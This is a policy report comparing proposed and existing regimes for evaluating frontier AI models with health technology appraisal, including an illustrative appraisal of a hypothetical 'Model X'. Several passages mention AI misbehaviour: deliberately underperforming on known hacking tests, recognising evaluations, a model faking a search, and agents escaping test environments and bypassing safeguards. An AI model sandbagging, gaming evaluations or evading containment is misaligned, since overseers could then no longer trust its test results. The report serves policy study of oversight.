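*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, but waiting for better evidence may expose people to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and allows public bodies to check it. Several people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

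The law relies more on trust than on verification. California can penalise a developer that breaks the promises in its framework, but the developer decides what to promise. One company might promise to add safeguards once its model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, while another promises only to "respond appropriately" to growing capabilities. A court could enforce the first promise, but the second is so vague that the company making it risks very little. NICE's criteria are strict because the companies whose products it appraises do not write them.

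California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity. The Carnegie report calls the law a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks, so weak standards in California could spread.

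### METR's review of Anthropic

Private groups are sometimes shown more than governments are. In November 2026, METR, an American non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, examined whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up because AI was helping with the research. Faster progress would leave any tester less time before the next model arrives, though this assessment was not itself a test of a model before release.

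Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, but readers could not check the findings properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could speed up other developers. By contrast, much of what NICE redacts concerns prices.

METR at least told readers that it had relied on this evidence and that Anthropic had removed it. Readers can see exactly where the argument becomes impossible to follow, and those who trust METR can still give its conclusion some weight. A developer assessing itself could have left the evidence out without telling anyone.

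The MP Liam Byrne soon raised the redactions in Parliament. He asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, whether developers would accept the principle of independent checks when Anthropic had just redacted so much of an evaluator's evidence (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham replied that the principles had come partly from talking directly with leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention was needed.

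A developer can want outside scrutiny in general and still resist it on a particular document. METR saw the data because Anthropic allowed it to, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. METR could not make Anthropic defend its redactions in public, whereas NICE can require this of a drug company.

### The case for secrecy

Some of this information is dangerous to publish, such as the methods testers use to get round a model's safeguards. It can also include flaws the model has found in other companies' software, which attackers could use until those companies fix them. Officials could also argue that publishing a precise threshold for hacking ability would reveal to hostile governments which attacks American agencies fear most.

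Publishing a test can also make its results unreliable. A developer that knew the 100 tasks in a hacking test could train its model to fail those tasks while leaving its other abilities intact, so the model would look safer than it was. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, noted that AISI would not disclose its detailed results and methods, to prevent manipulation. Drug trials do not have this weakness, because a company cannot make a tablet that lowers blood pressure only in trial patients.

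Anthropic's argument about rivals is harder to judge. If the redacted evidence showed other developers how to speed up their research, publishing it could leave everyone less time to make the next models safe. But a company that only wanted to protect a commercial advantage would give the same reason. Readers cannot tell which motive is behind the redaction, so someone independent needs to see the evidence and decide whether the redaction is justified.

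These arguments support keeping particular tasks, methods of attack and unfixed flaws secret, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping the framework secret. An exam board can publish the syllabus and the pass mark without revealing the questions. The American government could likewise publish the kinds of ability it tests, who decides, how long they have, what happens when a model meets the threshold, and what right a developer has to challenge the finding, without helping anyone attack a hospital.

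California has a sensible rule for redacting the documents that developers must publish. Developers can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An appraisal body could add a date to review each redaction, since a software flaw, for example, no longer needs to be secret once everyone has installed the fix.

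The most sensitive criteria might have to stay classified for longer. In that case, the outside assessors proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would be a reasonable substitute for publication. They could check whether officials had applied the threshold consistently, although the public would still have to trust the assessors.

### The regimes compared

None of these regimes requires anyone to weigh a new model's added benefit against its dangers, which is the central judgement in HTA. They differ considerably in the features an appraisal body might borrow.

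| | Fixed criteria | Published reasons | Review after use | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Public research areas, but no public pass mark | Research and selected findings; no verdict on release | Tests some models after launch | None; developers choose whether to give access |
| United States, EO 14409 | Classified, and limited to hacking | None; framework still secret in early November | Incident reports, according to the AI task force | Voluntary on paper, with strong informal pressure |
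| European Union | Duties in law; developers set their own limits on risk | Reports go to the AI Office; the public gets summaries at most | Updates at least every six months for top models, and incident reports | Can demand documents, restrict or withdraw models, and impose fines |
| California, SB 53 | Each developer's own published framework | Developer's report on each model, with redactions | Incident reports | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
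| METR's review of Anthropic | METR's own methods | Full report, minus most of the key evidence | Only if the developer cooperates again | None |

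## Proposals of 2026 for a standing body

Several proposals from 2026 would give a standing body at least part of the work of appraising frontier models. In June, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for binding certification of frontier models, and OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate them without giving the government a veto over their release. In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, used *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to propose a standards body that the industry would mostly pay for. The same month, two members of Congress put forward a bill to license private auditors. In November, a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in British policy.

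Amodei and OpenAI disagree about whether the body should be able to block a release, a power that licensing regulators have and HTA bodies lack. Amodei's binding certification would keep a model that failed off the market. OpenAI's plan is closer to HTA because it leaves the release decision to the developer, but an evaluation without a veto achieves little unless buyers and the public can read it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial stake in the choice, since a veto could delay their own releases and an expensive certificate could keep out smaller rivals.

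### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis wants the United States to set up a body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. Those firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI body would also be under federal oversight, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from AI companies, because the body would have to hire first-rate researchers and pay for a lot of computing.

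The process would work like this:

1. The standards body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class".
2. The developer of such a model shares it with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that concern national security.
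4. Developers take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities.

Using test scores to decide which models to review avoids a weakness of thresholds based on computing power, because a small model that matched the largest ones would still be reviewed. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Hassabis expects developers to want the label because it would carry prestige. A company that advertises its scores would find it hard to hide them, though one that releases its models free of charge has less to lose from a low score.

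The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, since models soon get top marks on old ones. Developers would help design the early tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could still publish the abilities it tests and the level of danger it accepts.

Hassabis describes a fairly detailed plan for assessment but writes very little about appraisal. He does not explain what level of danger would make a model fail, who would make the final decision, or whether a developer could appeal. He wants developers to publish model cards, which describe a model's technical details, but he does not mention publishing the body's own findings. Although he expects AI to bring enormous benefits, such as faster drug discovery, he does not include them in the tests.

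The standing body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough, which goes well beyond anything an HTA body does. A company that worries about its rivals might agree to slow down only if they all did, which is a good reason to give this job to a shared institution. The decision would be hard to make if those companies funded the body.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan of this type three days after Hassabis published his. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. In the meantime, the government went ahead with voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409, which, like Hassabis's plan, allow up to 30 days with a model. The first stage of his plan would therefore change fairly little for the largest developers, apart from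 who does the testing. The second stage, when a model would have to pass, would change much more.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely on private auditors instead of a single body. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each of the largest developers would have to retain one. The bill is by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte introduced it in July.

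The duty would apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Smaller developers would have lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new frontier model. A young company with a very capable model but few customers would therefore not need an IVO. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is odd because better training methods tend to make dangerous abilities cheaper to produce.

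#### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the bill, an IVO would have to assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Current regimes leave out this judgement. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon.

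Suppose an IVO values a model's benefits at $5 billion a year and the damage from a catastrophe at $200 billion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of a catastrophe is below 2.5% a year. An IVO that estimates the chance at 1% would be satisfied, while one that estimates it at 4% would not, and nobody has the data to show which is right. The bill also has no equivalent of NICE's threshold, so each IVO would have to decide how much benefit justifies a risk to people's lives.

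The test counts all of a model's benefits, including those people could get without it, whereas an HTA body would count only the benefits the model adds. If existing models could already do $4.8 billion of the work in the example, the new one adds only $0.2 billion. Assuming the danger is entirely new, the acceptable chance of a catastrophe then falls from 2.5% to 0.1%.

The bill sets the comparator for dangerous information more carefully. A developer can disregard information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model, so it could not excuse a weapon recipe by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. This avoids the mistake NICE made with the newer multiple sclerosis drugs. But another clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a rival's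 chatbot is publicly available.

#### Reports on the developer

The IVO would assess the developer's safety framework, management and precautions, including precautions for models the developer uses only inside the company. It would report at least every six months, but developers would not have to wait for a report before releasing a model.

If an IVO submits its report on 1 March, the developer and the Under Secretary receive it at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it. The developer must explain by 15 March what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO must give its opinion by 22 March on whether that is enough. The developer publishes a redacted version of the report by 31 March. If it releases a new model on 2 April, it must publish its own account of the risks by then, but the IVO's next regular report might not arrive until September.

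If the IVO concludes that new information, unexpected abilities or changes to a model have invalidated an earlier finding, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, for instance after a serious incident, which developers must normally report within 72 hours. These review rules are much stricter than NICE's, although the seven-day rule helps only if the IVO notices that something has changed.

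The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them. If federal officials or a participating state attorney general think it has removed too much, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the decision and can read the full report. Other readers cannot prompt such a review. The government's copies would also be exempt from freedom of information requests, which Protect Democracy used to seek the secret testing framework.

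An unfavourable report would not take a model off the market. The bill itself requires only that the developer explain how it will respond, although the Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. An IVO would thus work rather like an HTA body, publishing findings that others could act on.

#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The assessor would therefore be separate from the decision-maker, as in Germany.

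| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provisional order takes effect | As soon as the developer receives it |
| Developer asks for a hearing | Within 10 days |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | Within 30 days of the request |
| Provisional order ends, unless a final order replaces it | After 45 days at the latest |
| Final order ends | After 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

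At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the evidence and show that it supports the order. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and developers could challenge a final order in court. A person who broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful offender could go to prison.

This procedure would be the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out much of the improvisation of summer 2026. It includes time limits and written reasons, and comes close to what an AI appraisal body would need in an emergency. Its main weakness is that the Secretary would have to notify Congress of a provisional order but would not have to publish it, so a suspension could last 45 days without an official public explanation.

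The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Such rules make up most of California's SB 53. Developers would like having a single set of rules. But the bill does not delay this ban, and large developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks, so California could lose the power to enforce its rules before the federal ones began.

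### Who should pay the testers?

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote their critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the US standards institute. They think a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but only if its designers first settle who will pay for it, what it will be allowed to see and how much its tests can prove.

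Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with the credit ratings that helped to undermine public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid agencies to rate the investments they issued, so an agency had a reason to please its customers. FINRA tries to limit such influence by requiring public members of its board to outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues say this may not be enough, because public members can develop their own conflicts of interest.

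The comparison with credit ratings fits IVOs even better. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer would deal with a single standards body, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could choose among several IVOs, each of which would propose its own methods. A strict IVO might lose clients to a lenient one. The bill partly protects against this by requiring the Under Secretary to reject applicants that are not independent of the industry, and by allowing an IVO to lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. But IVOs would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would weaken their incentive to be careful.

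HTA bodies also take money from the companies they judge, but on different terms:

| | Who sets the price | Can the company choose another assessor? | What happens if it does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | NICE, to recover its costs | No | NICE can pause the appraisal |
| Hassabis's body | Not yet settled | No | Little at first; later it could lose access to the US market |
| IVOs | Probably a contract between the two | Yes, among those with a licence | A penalty of up to $1 million a day for having no IVO |

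When companies fund the body that appraises them, the size of each company's share of the budget matters as much as the fact that it pays. A large drug company pays NICE £186,100 for an appraisal, and NICE can afford to lose one such fee. A standards body for AI would have only a few large payers. If it cost $300 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay $50 million. While the scheme was still voluntary, a developer could withdraw after a bad result and force the body to cut a sixth of its work.

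Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work to reduce this influence. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, including the definition of a safe model. AI companies could pay for the testing software and equipment that all evaluators would share. Institutions with a record of public service would then test the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a defence research organisation, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

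The case for keeping company money out of standard-setting is strong, because a small change in a standard can affect every later decision. When British ministers raised NICE's threshold, they changed the likely result for many drugs at once. A developer that helped to pay for an AI standard could gain far more from a slightly weaker definition of danger than from favourable treatment in one test. But the paper does not identify a source for the neutral money.

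Taxes are the obvious source of funding, and the sums need not be large. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said in December that AISI gets 0.004% of global AI spending (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). If that refers to AISI's £66 million of funding, the world spends about £1.65 trillion on AI. A levy of 0.01% on that spending would raise £165 million, two and a half times AISI's funding. The industry would still bear the cost, but if governments collected the levy by law, no developer could stop paying because it disliked a result.

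#### Access and immature tests

Funding alone does not give an evaluator access to models. Companies now usually grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act would go further by giving an IVO a legal right of access to unredacted records and to the developer's staff and systems. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material limits on what it could examine.

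The paper raises equal concern about the tests, whose results often appear without a margin of error. A certificate issued on one day may also not describe the system a month later. The paper therefore proposes certifying how a developer manages and monitors its models, as IVOs would, instead of certifying a particular model at a particular time. This deals with the evidence decay that worried Hill and colleagues. Yet a careful company can still produce a dangerous model, and a certificate for the company's procedures will tell a hospital or bank little about that model.

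An HTA body would judge the product itself and grade its own certainty. Nguyen and colleagues come close to such grading when they recommend stating plainly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. A standing body could both check the developer's procedures and publish a provisional judgement on each model.

The proposal would also set secrecy rules in advance. The public would see unclassified ratings, developers would get confidential findings, and the details of dangerous abilities would stay classified. NICE treats confidential prices similarly. A public rating would improve on the secrecy of current American tests, although a rating without an explanation is less than NICE provides.

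### Ten gaps in British policy

The Commons committee began hearing evidence for its inquiry on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first and explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them the same day, followed by AISI and government officials.

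The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) five weeks later. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party. *Guardrails for growth* argues that Britain will not get the full economic benefit of AI if people do not trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. In these incidents, AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards.

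The committee organised its concerns into ten gaps. Only about half have an equivalent in HTA:

| Gap | Nearest equivalent in HTA |
|---|---|
| Defining the harms and acceptable risks | The scope and the threshold |
| Statutory powers for access to models | NICE's full access to a company's economic model |
| Independent verification of safety claims | The external assessment group |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | None |
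| Safety evidence before release | The company's evidence submission |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Review triggers, in part |
| Power to stop a model | None; the licensing regulator has this power |
| Stronger safeguards for irreversible release | None |
| Liability and redress | None; mainly a matter for the courts |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

The British government could therefore copy NICE closely and still leave several of these gaps open. Irreversible release is the hardest to fit into the template. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. Managed access depends on the NHS being able to stop paying for a disappointing drug, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after a second appraisal. An appraisal body would have to demand stronger evidence before an open-weight release than before a release through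 the developer's own servers, which the developer can shut off.

The lack of a definition of acceptable risk also affects most of the other gaps. An official with the power to stop a model needs to know what level of danger justifies stopping it, and an independent tester needs to know what to look for. Parliament could define acceptable risk without waiting for better tests, because how much danger to accept is a political judgement.

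The Prime Minister responded to some of these concerns on 30 November. He told MPs that he wanted to start a new conversation about AI and read from a letter that AISI had sent the day before. AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that nobody could be sure whether AI might eventually do this without humans. Byrne, who chairs the committee, said that its report had set out many of the principles the Prime Minister adopted. These were international principles, however, and within a week the government showed that it was still far from making them British law.

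### The British dispute over mandatory testing

At the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December, Metreweli asked developers from Silicon Valley to Shanghai to let independent testers examine their models before release, according to Constantin, and said that "released models cannot be recalled". CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reported that she also warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" and a period of widespread cyber disruption.

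The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to require such tests. He told the BBC that it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Press Association, 2026). According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which limits what a British law can achieve, and that a law only Britain adopted could restrict its access to their technology.

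The first part is largely right about a British veto. If Britain blocked a model that went on sale in America, criminals abroad could still use it to attack British computers. British companies would be unable to use the model, including those that wanted it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

The worry about access is also reasonable, because a drug company may decide that a country's terms are not worth accepting, as Eisai might if Germany insists on a very low price for lecanemab. The EU has given itself strong powers over frontier models and developers still launch there, but it is a much larger market than Britain. A 30-day wait for British tests might persuade a developer to launch in Britain last.

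But Britain can lose access even without passing a law, as it did in September when the White House intervened. The voluntary system did not overcome American pressure, although a legal duty to share models might not have done so either.

The objections are much weaker against closing the other gaps on the committee's list, several of which Parliament could fill without giving anyone a veto. A duty to report serious incidents, or to let AISI examine a model already on sale in Britain, need not delay a launch. Britain could also accept another country's tests, much as European agencies share one assessment of a new drug.

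Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, holds a position between Metreweli's and Reynolds's. He wants better testing first, so that people understand and control powerful AI systems before they turn to regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). This is sensible if regulation means a detailed pass mark, because nobody yet knows where to set one. However, AISI cannot test a model that a developer refuses to share, so better testing may itself need a law on access.

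Ministers had sounded more open to legislation earlier in the autumn. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Reynolds has now argued against one of the main interventions. The government normally replies to select committees within two months, so it should respond more fully to the ten gaps by mid-January 2027.

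Some of the pressure for a law comes from concern about harms other than catastrophes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes harm from AI that profiles prisoners, flags workers for disciplinary action and creates sexualised fake images of women and girls. The committee found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their products. A standing body that tested only for hacking and weapons would not address the harms the committee describes. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn that the public will not trust a body that examines only what companies and security agencies fear.

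### Which HTA features the designs have

OpenAI's plan has the advisory status of an HTA body, while Amodei's certification has the veto of a licensing regulator. The other three designs compare as follows:

| HTA feature or related power | Hassabis | FRONTIER Act | Commons committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | Published benchmarks possible, but no pass mark yet | A general test in law; each IVO proposes its own methods | Identifies the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks as a gap |
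| Independent assessment | Standards body, mostly with industry money | IVO that the developer chooses | Identifies it as a gap |
| Benefits weighed against harms | No | Yes, but counts total benefits instead of added ones | Not a separate gap |
| Published reasons | Does not mention publishing the body's findings | Redacted reports and final emergency orders | Not a separate gap |
| Appeals | None described | Hearings and court review for emergency orders | Not a separate gap |
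| Review after use | Work on critical vulnerabilities | Reports at least every six months, with review triggers | Identifies incident reporting as a gap |
| Power to block a release | Yes, once the tests are compulsory | Only in an emergency | Identifies the power to stop a model as a gap |

The FRONTIER Act shares the most features with HTA, but it lacks an appraisal of each model before release. Hassabis would examine every frontier model early enough to influence its release, but his plan does not include published reasons or any weighing of benefits. The committee identifies the need for independent assessment and for evidence before release, but it does not list the weighing of benefits or the right to appeal as separate gaps. Neither American design compares a model's benefits with what people could already do without it.

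## One frontier model taken through a health-style appraisal

Suppose a developer wants to release a new general-purpose model, Model X, and a standing body designed like NICE has to appraise it first. Model X can write, program, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a company's computers by itself. The developer expects to handle 200 million requests a day on its own servers, and may later publish the model's weights for anyone to download. Every figure about Model X is illustrative.

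Some steps of the appraisal would work much as they do for a medicine. Others would need a new design, and several would fail.

| Step | For a medicine | For Model X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One product for one group of patients | Anyone, for almost any task | Needs change |
| Comparator | The treatment patients get now | Differs between ordinary users and attackers | Needs change |
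| Company's submission and outside critique | Trial data and an economic model | Test records and an exact copy of the model | Carries over |
| Evidence on common faults | Trials with patients | Tests that imitate ordinary use | Needs change |
| Evidence on rare disasters | Seldom central | No feasible set of tests is large enough | Fails |
| Weighing benefits against harms | Extra cost against extra QALYs | Depends on a probability that nobody can measure | Fails for disasters |
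| Committee, published reasons and appeals | Public, with some redactions | Public, with more redactions | Carries over |
| Force of the verdict | The health service pays or refuses | No single buyer | Fails |
| Timing | Months | About 30 days | Needs change |
| Harm before release | Other authorities approve the trials | No equivalent | Fails |
| Second appraisal | The payer can stop paying | The developer can switch off its own servers, but not other people's copies | Carries over for hosted models; fails for published weights |

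The developer's submission and the outside critique carry over best from drug appraisal. A drug company has to give NICE full access to its economic model, and the developer could hand over its test records and a copy of Model X. Outside assessors could repeat the tests, change the assumptions and publish a critique. A committee could then grade the findings and explain its judgement, as committees do in Germany and England. Appeals would need faster rules, because NICE allows 15 working days to lodge one, which would take up most of a 30-day review.

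### One hazard or one use at a time

A scope for Model X in the usual format would give the population as everyone and the use as almost anything, which would leave the assessors with no idea what to test. The best way round this is to appraise one hazard or one use at a time. The body could set questions like these:

| | A hazard | A use |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Amateurs trying to break into a company's network | Programmers in small firms |
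| Intervention | Model X, with and without its safeguards | Model X as sold |
| Comparator | The best model that anyone can download | The model they use now |
| Outcome | Share of practice networks they break into | Working code per week, serious faults and cost |

Assessors could answer either question with an ordinary experiment. But the body would need many such questions, and narrow questions can miss harms that come from a combination of abilities. For example, a model might both find a flaw in a hospital's software and write a convincing email to the one employee who could let an attacker in.

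A list of hazards also covers only what somebody has already thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined the first 15 failures in an AI agent system already in everyday use. The operators' existing audit would have fully prevented none of them, and 12 involved something the audit had never considered. The guards they added afterwards block the same kind of failure in 87% of cases. Fifteen incidents in one system are a small sample, but the pattern is believable because a checklist is good at stopping old problems from recurring but poor at finding new ones. An appraisal body should therefore spend part of its testing budget on open-ended searches, in which skilled people use Model X without a script.

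### Compared with what?

Suppose Model X completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. How much danger it adds depends on the comparator:

| Comparator | Its score | What Model X adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary software | 5% | 55 points |
| The best model that anyone can download | 45% | 15 points |
| The developer's previous model | 52% | 8 points |
| A rival's newest model | 59% | 1 point |

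Ordinary users and attackers would have different alternatives without Model X, so they need different comparators, though the developer would naturally prefer the last row. A programmer would probably turn to the rival's model, which makes it the right comparator for the benefits. An attacker would more likely use the downloadable model, because the rival would try to block them and no company can switch off the downloadable one. By that reasoning, Model X adds little for the programmer and rather more for the attacker.

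If a rival will release an equally capable model in three months, the appraisal should attribute only three months of benefits and danger to Model X. But every developer could make the same argument about its rivals, and then no release would count as responsible for any benefit or harm. The body could guard against this by also reporting each score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year. NICE had no such baseline when it compared the newer multiple sclerosis drugs with older drugs of doubtful value.

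### What a clean record proves

Testers now send Model X 10,000 requests, and none produces a dangerous answer. Surgeons have to interpret the same kind of result when an operation has never led to a particular complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

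The rule gives the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still be plausible. If each test fails with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For Model X, 10,000 clean tests are still consistent with up to 300 dangerous answers per million requests.

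| Clean tests | Upper limit per million requests | Upper limit per day for Model X |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 60,000 |
| 1 million | 3 | 600 |
| 3 billion | 0.001 | 0.2 |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. The paper tries to close this gap by measuring how likely each test query is to produce a failure, even if that query has not produced one yet, and extrapolating from the worst queries.

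A committee should not mistake the upper limit for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead. With no failures to count, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. After the 10,000 clean tests, a statistician who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect about 100 dangerous answers per million. One who started with the Jeffreys prior, another standard assumption, would expect about 50.

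*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that the rule can also distort comparisons. If an older model passed 100,000 tests and Model X has passed 10,000, the upper limits are 30 and 300 failures per million, so Model X looks ten times as dangerous even though neither model has failed a test.

Testers also have to decide when to stop. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, build on a classic method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. Applied to testing, the method counts the kinds of failure seen exactly once and divides by the number of sessions. If 10,000 sessions with Model X produced 12 such kinds, the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 12 in 10,000. But a tester who keeps checking this estimate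 will be tempted to stop when it happens to be low. Li and colleagues provide an upper limit on this chance that remains valid whenever the tester stops, so an appraisal body could set a stopping rule in its criteria in advance.

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, so they do not cover attackers, who choose their inputs. Models can also often recognise tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

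Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have a better method for common faults than a set of artificial tests. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved, which gave them a forecast they could check after release. Where the rate of a fault changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time on the categories the researchers could compare, against 54% for OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It also predicted that the model would misuse its browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

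A health agency would like this design because the developer states its prediction before release and anyone with the data can later check it. An outside body could try the method without the developer's private records, but when Williams and colleagues used public conversations instead, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The method is much weaker for rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

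### A controlled trial of AI help

Drug regulators trust randomised trials more than any other evidence, and researchers have run one to study whether AI could help novices make a virus, a hazard that worries AI testers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model the making of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

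Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

This experiment is close to what an HTA body would design for one hazard. It had a sensible comparator and measured what people could do, whereas most AI tests measure what the model can do. Even with access to the models of mid-2025, 73 of 77 novices failed to finish the work. The results also make it unlikely that access has a very large effect on a typical task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which tests of the models alone could not have revealed.

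The trial could not settle whether AI gives novices a smaller but still dangerous advantage. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed roughly 600 people.

The verdict would therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. In Germany, a company must prove its drug's benefit, so an inconclusive trial counts against the drug. If a developer had to prove that its model gave novices no meaningful help, this trial would not be enough, because the plausible range includes a more than twofold increase. The model would pass on the same evidence if the appraisal body had to prove the danger.

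A larger trial would still measure average novices, whereas a disaster may need only one unusually able or well-funded person. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. The newest models in the trial were also already six months old when the results appeared in February 2026, so an appraisal of Model X could not rely on those results without new evidence.

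### Weighing benefits against a disaster

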